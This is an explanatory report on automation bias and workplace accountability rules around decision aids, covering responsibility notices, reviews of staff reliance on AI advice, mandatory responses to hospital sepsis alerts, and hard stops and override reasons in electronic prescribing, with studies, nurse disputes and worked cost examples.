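|---|---|
| No special rule | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. But the groups were small, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 10, so a modest effect is still possible. Equal responsibility may have reduced accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Equal responsibility did make physicians' confidence a much poorer guide to whether they were right.

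The reminder at the moment of disagreement improved accuracy by 12.5 points. Physicians who received these reminders agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those with full responsibility or no special rule. All groups had been about equally accurate before seeing the advice. These results suggest that the reminders may have worked mainly by reducing underuse, getting physicians to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. Liu and Wu partly credit the improvement to less automation bias, but they did not separately report how often physicians followed wrong advice. They also suggest that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time.

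Neither experiment supports relying on a responsibility clause to reduce automation bias. Both were simulations in which no real patient or applicant could be harmed, and a clause with legal force might have more effect than a sentence on a screen. Still, the wording alone will probably have little effect, because most professionals already know they are responsible. The notice also does not identify which advice is wrong, give them time to check it, or ensure that anyone will ask about their decisions.

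The way an organisation uses the aid can also make the notice less effective. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 people read about a fictional legal decision in which an AI had a small, medium or large role. The larger its role, the less responsibility they attributed to the human reviewer. The descriptions also differed in how much authority the reviewer had, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Participants were judging someone else's responsibility, but if reviewers see their own position the same way, a clause that makes them fully responsible for a decision made largely by software may not convince them.

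### When someone will review the decision

People who expect a review may prepare the explanation they think the reviewer wants. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, or a reward for accurate ones. Some had also heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly. Those who expected feedback or a reward and had heard the supervisor's opinion gave harsher ratings that were less accurate overall.

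The same situation may arise in a workplace with an official aid. If managers have bought a system and praised it, staff may assume that a reviewer will side with its advice. A review would then increase commission errors, because following the advice is the easiest decision to defend. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it fits the behaviour of the Kentucky judges, who departed less from the risk score once the state had attached a recommendation to it.

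Reviews can also have the opposite effect. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to sort images and showed them an AI recommendation after each first answer. An evaluator would help choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. The evaluator would see only the accuracy of some workers' final answers, but for others would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

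Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when reliance was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch. This happened even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session. Assuring them that the evaluator knew about their good record did not help either.

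Their fear had some basis. Almog later rehired some of the workers to evaluate one another, and each worker's pay depended on their partner's accuracy. They marked people down slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

All the workers in Almog's experiment expected a review of their results. The harm came from also measuring how often they accepted advice, which is a crude form of process accountability. Like the override rate, this measure does not distinguish good acceptances from bad ones. Monitoring it can make staff look independent without making them check the advice. To learn whether they check, a reviewer would have to examine cases with known answers or look at what staff consulted before deciding.

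Having to justify a judgement also has mixed effects in work without automated aids. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, 247 students watched recordings of simulated subordinates, and those who had to justify their ratings in writing rated performance more accurately. Russo, Meloy and a colleague studied how professionals distort new information to favour whichever option is already ahead. Accountability reduced this distortion to a limited extent among salespeople but not among auditors, according to a press release from INFORMS, an operations research society (*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions*, 2000).

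Accountability can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of people who made predictions with the help of research findings, accountability raised confidence whether or not the predictions were right. A manager therefore has little reason to treat a confident written justification as evidence of a careful check. Accountability also led account staff, who deal with clients, to give the research more weight, while it led creative staff to give it less. The same rule might reduce automation bias in one team and increase underuse of automated advice in another.

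### Blame for bad results

Personal consequences may have more effect than a notice. The third study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared 863 people who answered questions with or without AI advice and with or without added stakes. The stakes raised the share of correct answers by about 5.5 percentage points among people with the advice but had almost no effect among those without it. They also made people with the advice about six points more likely to withhold judgement. A workplace rule that lets staff refer cases they cannot resolve would give them a similar option.

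The gain in accuracy was modest, and workplaces seldom penalize following wrong advice and overriding right advice as evenly as experiments do. In the cost model, punishing only overrides that turn out badly discourages overriding but gives the user no more reason to make a perfect check. If an employer instead punishes only following wrong advice, raising the loss from that error from 10 to 15, the user will spend up to 1.5 on a check instead of 1.0. But the threshold for overriding falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so a user who cannot check will reject some advice that is probably right.

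Staff may not know how blame will be shared when automated advice is wrong. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK study based on interviews and focus groups, most participants agreed that clinicians should bear final responsibility for patient outcomes, but they disagreed about how far the developers or the hospital should share it. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked of wrong AI advice "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Staff who cannot answer that question have to guess whether it is safer for them to follow the advice or override it, and a policy stating only that the human is responsible does not resolve this.

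## Rules that oblige staff to act on an alert: sepsis in hospitals

Some hospitals require staff to act whenever software warns of sepsis. Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, cites official figures that 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 of them die. Patients need treatment early, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. KevinMD's *Nurse-initiated protocols for sepsis* (2025), an opinion piece, lists influenza, pancreatitis and heart failure among the conditions that early sepsis resembles. Requiring staff to respond to every alert lowers the risk that a busy nurse will dismiss a real case, but it also makes them respond to alerts they can see are wrong.

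### From patient data to treatment

Sepsis alert software reads temperatures, heart rates and laboratory results from the patient's electronic record. It combines these into a score, or compares them with a list of warning signs, and issues an alert when the result passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms.

The simplest systems count signs of sepsis. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a set of instructions for the hospital group's nurses, explains that a nurse receives an alert when a patient's record shows at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and at least one sign of a failing organ. Newer systems use machine learning to weigh far more information. Composer, at the University of California (UC) San Diego, uses more than 150 variables. Such models can also detect gradual changes. In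 Hagland's (2026) interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, a senior American nursing officer, gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours but sets off an ordinary alarm only at the last reading.

Hospitals differ in what they require staff to do after a warning. At UC San Diego, the nurse decides whether to pass it to the doctor, and may decide not to if tests for sepsis are already under way or other facts point to a different illness. At Goshen Health, according to Infection Control Today (2026), a unit secretary takes the alert to a doctor or other qualified clinician, and treatment begins only if that person still suspects sepsis. Northern Light's nurses must notify a doctor or other qualified clinician and record that they did so. They cannot dismiss an alert on their own, but they don't have to start treatment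 either. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a programme with stricter timing, in which the nurse must assess the patient within five minutes and record when the alert arrived, the assessment ended and the doctor was told.

The strictest rules require the nurse to order blood tests or start fluids before anyone has judged whether the patient is likely to have sepsis. The alert is then an instruction, even if the screen shows only "possible sepsis". KevinMD defends protocols that let nurses start care as a way to extend clinical judgement, not replace it. That is fair when the nurse agrees with the alert, because the nurse can act without waiting for a doctor. But a compulsory protocol gives a nurse who disagrees less freedom than before.

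Hospitals also face pressure from outside standards. In the US, a quality measure called SEP-1 tracks whether they give sepsis patients a set bundle of care on time, including blood tests, antibiotics and, for some patients, intravenous fluids. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* that the federal agency behind SEP-1 now includes it in a programme that ties hospital payments to quality.

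SEP-1 gives managers a reason to make staff act on every alert, although it does not require hospitals to use alerts or nurses to follow them. Treating a sepsis patient late lowers a hospital's compliance rate, but giving unnecessary blood tests to a patient without sepsis does not.

### Three disputes between nurses and hospitals

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the software had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. In *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, she says that she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test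 was negative.

UC Davis, however, said that it recommends but does not require steps such as drawing blood after an alert, and that it does not discipline nurses for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor.

In both accounts, the nurse contacts a doctor, but the accounts differ on whether the nurse needs permission and what happens after a mistake. A nurse who expects discipline will act on that expectation, whatever the written policy says. Staff may also have trouble finding out what the policy is. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that when UC Davis introduced a different monitoring device, nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts, and Beebe says managers had few clear answers.

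The same article describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

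Hart's objection would have been sound even if the woman did have sepsis, because her catheter showed that the usual treatment was dangerous for her. A protocol that requires the same treatment after every alert can therefore cause harm even when the alert is correct, so a more accurate model would not remove that risk.

At Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, a central team monitors patients remotely, and bedside staff must assess every alert it sends, but the rule does not require them to give treatment. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half the alerts are false. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in a nurses' union magazine, reports that Mitchell could spend close to an hour on false alerts, because he had to call the doctor and both then had to write a report. Kaiser told Scientific American that its tools support clinicians, that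 care teams make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

Whether such a rule is reasonable depends partly on how much harm the required action does when the alert is wrong. Suppose missing sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test. In the cost model described earlier, with no charge for overriding, a nurse should skip the test only when more than 98% sure that the alert is wrong (50/51). Few nurses can be that sure, so requiring the test may be sensible even though many results will be negative. Beebe's negative result does not show that she would do better than the software over many patients. But if giving fluids to a patient without sepsis is half as bad as missing sepsis, a nurse should withhold them when more than 67% sure that the alert is wrong. A hospital could reasonably require the test and leave the decision about fluids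 to someone who has examined the patient.

### Obeying an alert against one's own judgement

Beebe had considered other information and concluded that the alert was wrong, but she followed it because of the rule, so her decision was not automation bias. An easier way to override the alert might have changed her decision, but training about the software's errors would not have.

The charge nurse at St. Rose is harder to classify. Insisting on fluids after hearing about the catheter could mean that the nurse trusted the software more than the patient's visible condition, or believed that the protocol left no choice. The hospital cannot tell which from the order alone, but it could learn more by letting staff record disagreement with an alert even when they comply. The rule would be the problem if nurses often disagreed and later proved right, while if they rarely disagreed with false alerts,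 the hospital would have reason to suspect that they were not checking.

A mandate might still lead to automation bias over time. Staff have little reason to check an alert if they cannot act on what they find, and clinicians in the Becker's article warn that staff who face penalties for overriding AI will rely on it more. In the same article, Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, says that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, though inexperience could explain this as well as any rule could.

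Requiring staff to respond to alerts can also contribute to omission errors, because responding to false alerts takes staff away from patients who have no alert. Beebe told Hwang that the sepsis alert "never went off" for some patients she had sent to intensive care. Mitchell said that the Modesto alerts created "a false sense of security", and that he found the sickest patients by asking other nurses whether they were worried about anyone.

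### The nurses' union surveys

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review reported that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the software, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The last two groups make up about 16% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 160 nurses.

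The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. According to its press release, 40% of nurses in facilities that score a patient's likely outcome, risk of complications or readiness to go home said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. In facilities that use devices to capture images and sounds for assessments such as pain scores, 29% said they could not change the software's assessment. The union's magazine later gave the 29% figure but left out that it applied only to those facilities.

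Neither survey can show how many American nurses must obey sepsis alerts. The 2024 questions were not specifically about sepsis alerts, and a nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to ignore it. The respondents also reported what they believed the rules were, and the UC Davis case shows that an employer may disagree.

The union has a stake in the survey results. Its 2024 press release calls for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and it has used its members' accounts to press for legislation. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against the technology. Nurses who had disagreed with software assessments may also have been more likely to reply. The surveys are still good evidence that many nurses believe they cannot freely override automated assessments.

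### The case for requiring a prompt response

The most widely cited evidence for responding promptly to alerts comes from studies of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that TREWS flagged nearly 32,000 cases over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis. Researchers later identified 9,805 sepsis cases, of which TREWS had caught 82%.

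The main analysis in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts staff confirmed later, dismissed or never addressed. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%, and the first antibiotic order came nearly two hours earlier.

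The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not randomize which alerts staff confirmed quickly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients with late confirmations may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without an alert. The invented example below shows how this could produce a difference in deaths even if quick confirmation had no effect. It assumes that 10% of patients die on calm shifts and 20% on overloaded ones, however quickly staff confirm the alert.

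| | Calm shifts | Overloaded shifts | Total | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 1,200 patients, 160 deaths | 13.3% |
| Confirmed late | 200 patients, 20 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths | 800 patients, 140 deaths | 17.5% |

In this example, mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, but only because more of them arrived on calm shifts. A rule requiring staff to confirm alerts within three hours would therefore save nobody, whereas hiring more nurses might.

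Confusing symptoms could have a similar effect. Doctors quickly confirm an obvious infection but may dismiss an alert for a patient whose symptoms suggest something else. If that patient has sepsis, the unusual symptoms may make the sepsis harder to treat, regardless of the hospital's rule on alerts.

Even if quick confirmation did save lives in the TREWS hospitals, requiring it might not reproduce the benefit. A clinician who confirmed an alert had judged that the patient probably had sepsis, and a rule can make clinicians respond within three hours without making their judgments correct. A rule to treat every flagged patient would also include the majority whom clinicians did not confirm as having sepsis. The high response rate may also be due more to the software than to any obligation. Smith reports that the researchers think clinicians adopted TREWS because it showed which factors had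 produced each alert.

The Composer system had promising results even though nurses could decide not to pass on its warnings. In-hospital sepsis mortality was 17% lower in the 145 days after its introduction than in the 705 days before, and compliance with the sepsis bundle was 10% higher. The earlier period included several waves of Covid-19, and this or other changes between the periods may explain part of the improvement. UC San Diego limits its emergency nurses to four patients each, which leaves them more time to consider an alert than many nurses have.

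*Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management* found that the emergency doctors who gave antibiotics fastest did not give them significantly more often to patients who proved to have no infection. This somewhat weakens the argument that mandates will hurry doctors into treating many patients who don't have an infection. In interviews, these fast doctors described doing several tasks in parallel and coordinating early with their team. Their results may reflect skill and teamwork, so doctors who speed up only because a rule requires it might not do as well.

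A rule for nurses may also affect what doctors do, since nurses often receive the alert first. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect doctors' compliance with the treatment process. A hospital that measures only whether doctors order the bundle on time could miss delays before the doctor hears of the alert.

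### Epic's first sepsis model and the burden of false alerts

A duty to act on every alert is less useful when the alerts are less accurate. The best-known example is the first sepsis model from Epic, whose record software serves 54% of patients in the US. In an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis. These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, which gives the following numbers.

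| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

A rule to act on every alert would make staff respond to 159 patients without sepsis to reach 22 with it, and it would not help the other 44 patients with sepsis. If each false alert took an hour, as Mitchell described at Modesto, which uses a different system, the false alerts would take about 159 hours. That time might be worthwhile if staff would otherwise have missed the 22 patients.

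However, staff may already have suspected sepsis in many of them. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's success rate was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians were already worried. An alert based on their own suspicion gives them little new information, so a duty to respond to it mostly adds work.

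In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model. Requiring them to acknowledge every alert could have raised that figure without making the alerts more accurate. These tests were of an old model, and Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found improved outcomes and that a second version performs better.

Some hospitals have tried to reduce the work of responding to alerts. According to AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, the American health system WellSpan first used a team of on-site nurses. Compliance with the bundle rose and mortality fell, but these gains did not last once the team took on other duties. WellSpan then gave the alerts to remote nurses, who assess the patient's condition and oversee treatment. This arrangement leaves less of the checking to bedside staff than the Modesto rule does.

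### Trials of alerts and required responses

Several trials have tested sepsis alerts, usually together with an expected response. An alert may achieve little without a strong response. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a visible septic-shock alert in random order. Clinicians gave early treatment to 39.0% of patients in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and patients received antibiotics about as soon with the alert as without it.

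The same review describes Gallo and colleagues' study of a general deterioration score. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, a nurse and a doctor met to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. The alert and meeting together reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. The contrast with Scott's result suggests that the meeting may have helped, but does not show it, because the two studies used different software and measured different outcomes.

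The SCREEN trial, published in March 2025, included 60,000 adults on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each ward introduced the alerts at a randomly chosen time, and the hospitals trained staff and expected them to acknowledge and document each alert. After statistical adjustment, fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on. The random timing makes this stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison. However, the control wards had neither the alerts nor the duty to acknowledge them, so the trial measured their combined effect.

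Other trials have added a reminder or sent the alert to a second person. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the software flagged the patient and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The review also describes a Thai trial in which a real-time alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

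*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, by Leisman, Deng and colleagues, is the closest test of added pressure. Their system identified patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of not receiving the full bundle within three hours. In alternate weeks, it paged clinicians a reminder. The main analysis covered 1,377 patients.

| | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
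| Clinicians ordered the full bundle | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| Patients received the full bundle | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Clinicians stopped antibiotics early | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| Patients died | 8.4% | 8.3% |

Leisman and colleagues found that reminders increased compliance but did not measurably reduce deaths, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the share of patients whose antibiotics clinicians soon stopped, unnecessary treatment did not clearly increase either. The reminders put more pressure on clinicians but left them free to decide, and most patients still did not receive the full bundle.

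Two trials in New York, both called SEPTIC, vary who sees a sepsis alert. It can appear when a nurse opens the patient's chart, when a clinician who can prescribe opens it, or in both cases. Veeva's listing for *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* gives 25,668 patients in four groups, and BiotechHunter's listing for *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* gives another 12,284. The trials can show whom to alert, but not whether the recipient should have to act. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, a Swiss evaluation published in January 2026, covers a whole programme that combines a standard treatment pathway with digital monitoring and rapid feedback to staff.

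None of these studies gave two groups of staff the same alert and obliged only one group to act on it. A direct test could require staff on some wards to start the protocol after every alert, require staff on others to assess the patient but let them decide against the protocol, and place no obligation on the rest. To measure automation bias as well as speed, researchers would have to count unnecessary treatments and the sepsis cases that the software missed, and record the time to antibiotics. The SCREEN and SEPTIC trials show that hospitals can run randomised studies of alerts on tens of thousands of patients.

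## Written reasons and blocked orders: electronic prescribing

Most alerts in electronic prescribing warn doctors against a drug they have chosen, whereas a sepsis alert prompts staff to do more. Overriding a prescribing alert means going ahead with the order, while accepting it usually means dropping the drug or changing the dose. Hospitals can set how much effort an override takes, from ignoring a line of text to phoning a pharmacist for permission.

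### From a passive notice to a blocked order

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a stored set of rules. The rules cover problems such as drug interactions, allergies, duplicate prescriptions, and doses too high for someone with weak kidneys. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied a system used by 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The system had about 5,000 rules on drug interactions alone.

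An order can break a rule even when nothing is wrong with it. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) give an example from two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may treat these as duplicates and issue several alerts. Other alerts use the wrong part of the record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that was based on the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis on admission.

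The hospital decides how much effort it takes to get past an alert.

| Type of alert | What the prescriber must do to go ahead | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | At most, that the notice appeared |
| Soft stop | Click to dismiss it | The time of the dismissal |
| Soft stop with a coded reason | Pick a reason from a list | A code that is easy to count but may be untrue |
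| Soft stop with a free-text reason | Type an explanation | A fact that no list foresaw, or a meaningless entry |
| Hard stop | Get approval from someone else, often a pharmacist | The blocked order and perhaps a note of the call |

Many hospitals use several of these at once. At the Harvard practices, the system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations until the doctor stopped one of the two drugs. It required a coded reason for less dangerous combinations and showed a passive notice for the mildest. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a Japanese hospital that made doctors enter a password to override an alert.

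Published studies do not use these terms consistently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses "hard stop" in the strict sense shown in the table. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing, which would include one that only requires picking a reason from a list. A finding that "hard stops" are safe or effective may therefore apply to a much weaker rule than a reader expects.

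Even a small burden adds up when alerts are frequent. The Saudi software issued more than three alerts for every medicine doctors ordered for inpatients. Over 31 months, staff at the two hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts. If each override took five seconds, the overrides took almost 5,900 hours in total.

A hard stop takes far more time per override. A doctor who gives up after a block also usually leaves no explanation, so the hospital doesn't learn whether the patient needed the drug.

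### What a nearly hard stop achieved

Requiring an answer to an alert may achieve very little. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a passive one. Both warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause bleeding. Clinicians dropped the drug after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the passive ones.

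*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a second trial, in which a bigger obstacle had a much bigger effect. The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to a new alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk.

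The new alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop because the second option did not involve a pharmacist.

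After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, where the software logged 148 alerts without showing them, the figure was 13.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also looked for treatment delays and found four. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The four patients' records showed no sign that the delays had caused an infection or clot, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had earlier been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

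The alerts in the new group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed how much bleeding it prevented. The trial's main measure could not settle the question either, because a clinician who gave up an urgently needed drug counted as a success if they did not reorder it within ten minutes.

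The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much a harder stop adds. The contrast fits the cost model's prediction that making overrides much harder also stops good ones. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example was a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A hard alert would block few good overrides in that case because the rule against prescribing it has almost no legitimate exceptions.

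Systematic reviews are more favourable to alerts in general. Almost all of the 69 studies covered by *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. The review notes two exceptions, Strom's trial and a study in which infections after heart surgery rose once an alert encouraged doctors to shorten preventive courses of antibiotics.

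According to TechTarget, Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of hard stops and concluded that these have an important role, but that researchers still need to find out how best to use them. In one reviewed study, staff probably accepted the hard stops because they rarely met one. Powers and colleagues also warned that hospitals should assess possible harms and keep involving users in the design, because a hard stop can prohibit an action outright.

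### When the alert is wrong

Most studies in working hospitals count how often doctors comply with alerts, so complying with a false alert counts as a good result. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, avoided this problem by writing cases with known answers. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each case listed medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient.

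Every student worked under three conditions. In some cases, the software issued an alert only for the unsafe medicine. In others, it missed the unsafe medicine and issued a false alert about a safe one. In the rest, students had no alerts and knew that nothing was checking their work.

| | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
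| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students without alerts missed about half of the unsafe medicines, and correct alerts helped greatly. But when the software failed to flag an unsafe medicine, students missed it almost 29 percentage points more often than they did without the software. These additional misses were omission errors caused by the aid. False alerts led to commission errors, raising the share of cases in which students withheld a safe medicine by 57 percentage points.

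The researchers had told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. The result resembles that of Skitka's flight task, where an order to verify every instruction made no significant difference.

If half of a hospital's alerts were false and its doctors behaved like these students, they would comply with about 78% of all alerts. About two-fifths of the alerts they followed would be false, so a manager who saw only the compliance rate could mistake it for a good result.

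Students could remove a medicine without explanation but had to enter a reason to keep it. According to the cost model, a one-sided requirement like this makes people follow advice they doubt. Lyell and colleagues did not test a version without the requirement, so it is unclear how many of the commission errors came from it and how many from trust in the software. The students were also inexperienced, and no real patients were at risk. Practising doctors, who override most of the alerts they see, would probably follow fewer false ones.

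### What override reasons reveal

A hospital may ask doctors to write down why they are overriding an alert, either to make them think or to learn where its alerts are wrong. Both aims depend on doctors giving true and specific reasons.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who later compared the overrides with patients' charts and clinical guidelines judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. With such a range, no general claim about whether doctors override too much can be right for every hospital. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

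Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors did what they said they would when they overrode advice. They examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drawn from almost 15,000 overrides over three years, and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that only 36% had ordered the necessary test in time. Of 35 who had promised to adjust the dose, 60% had done so or carried out suitable monitoring.

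These doctors were the heaviest overriders in their practices, so others may have done better. The reviewers also treated some drug combinations as inappropriate whatever the patient's circumstances, so they could have marked a specialist's override as inappropriate even if there was a good reason for it. These limitations less easily explain the gap between the monitoring doctors promised and the monitoring they did. An intention to monitor justifies an override only if the monitoring follows, and software could check that automatically by looking for the test result a few weeks later.

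At the Saudi hospitals, the recorded reasons contained almost no information. Staff had to choose from a list after each override. They chose "no overridden reason selected" 38% of the time and "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place, 43% of the time. Staff typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless strings like "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

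Alsaidan and colleagues had two clinical pharmacists review 307 of the overrides, and the pharmacists judged 79% appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, whereas four-fifths of all 4.2 million overrides concerned duplicate drugs, so the percentage does not apply to the full set. Still, it shows that a poor written reason is weak evidence of a poor decision. A doctor who gets several needless alerts for one warfarin order has little to explain. But a doctor who has learned to type "CCCC" at a duplicate-drug alert can do the same at an allergy alert. Allergy alerts most needed attention, because the pharmacists considered only 43% of overrides appropriate for one type and 62% for another.

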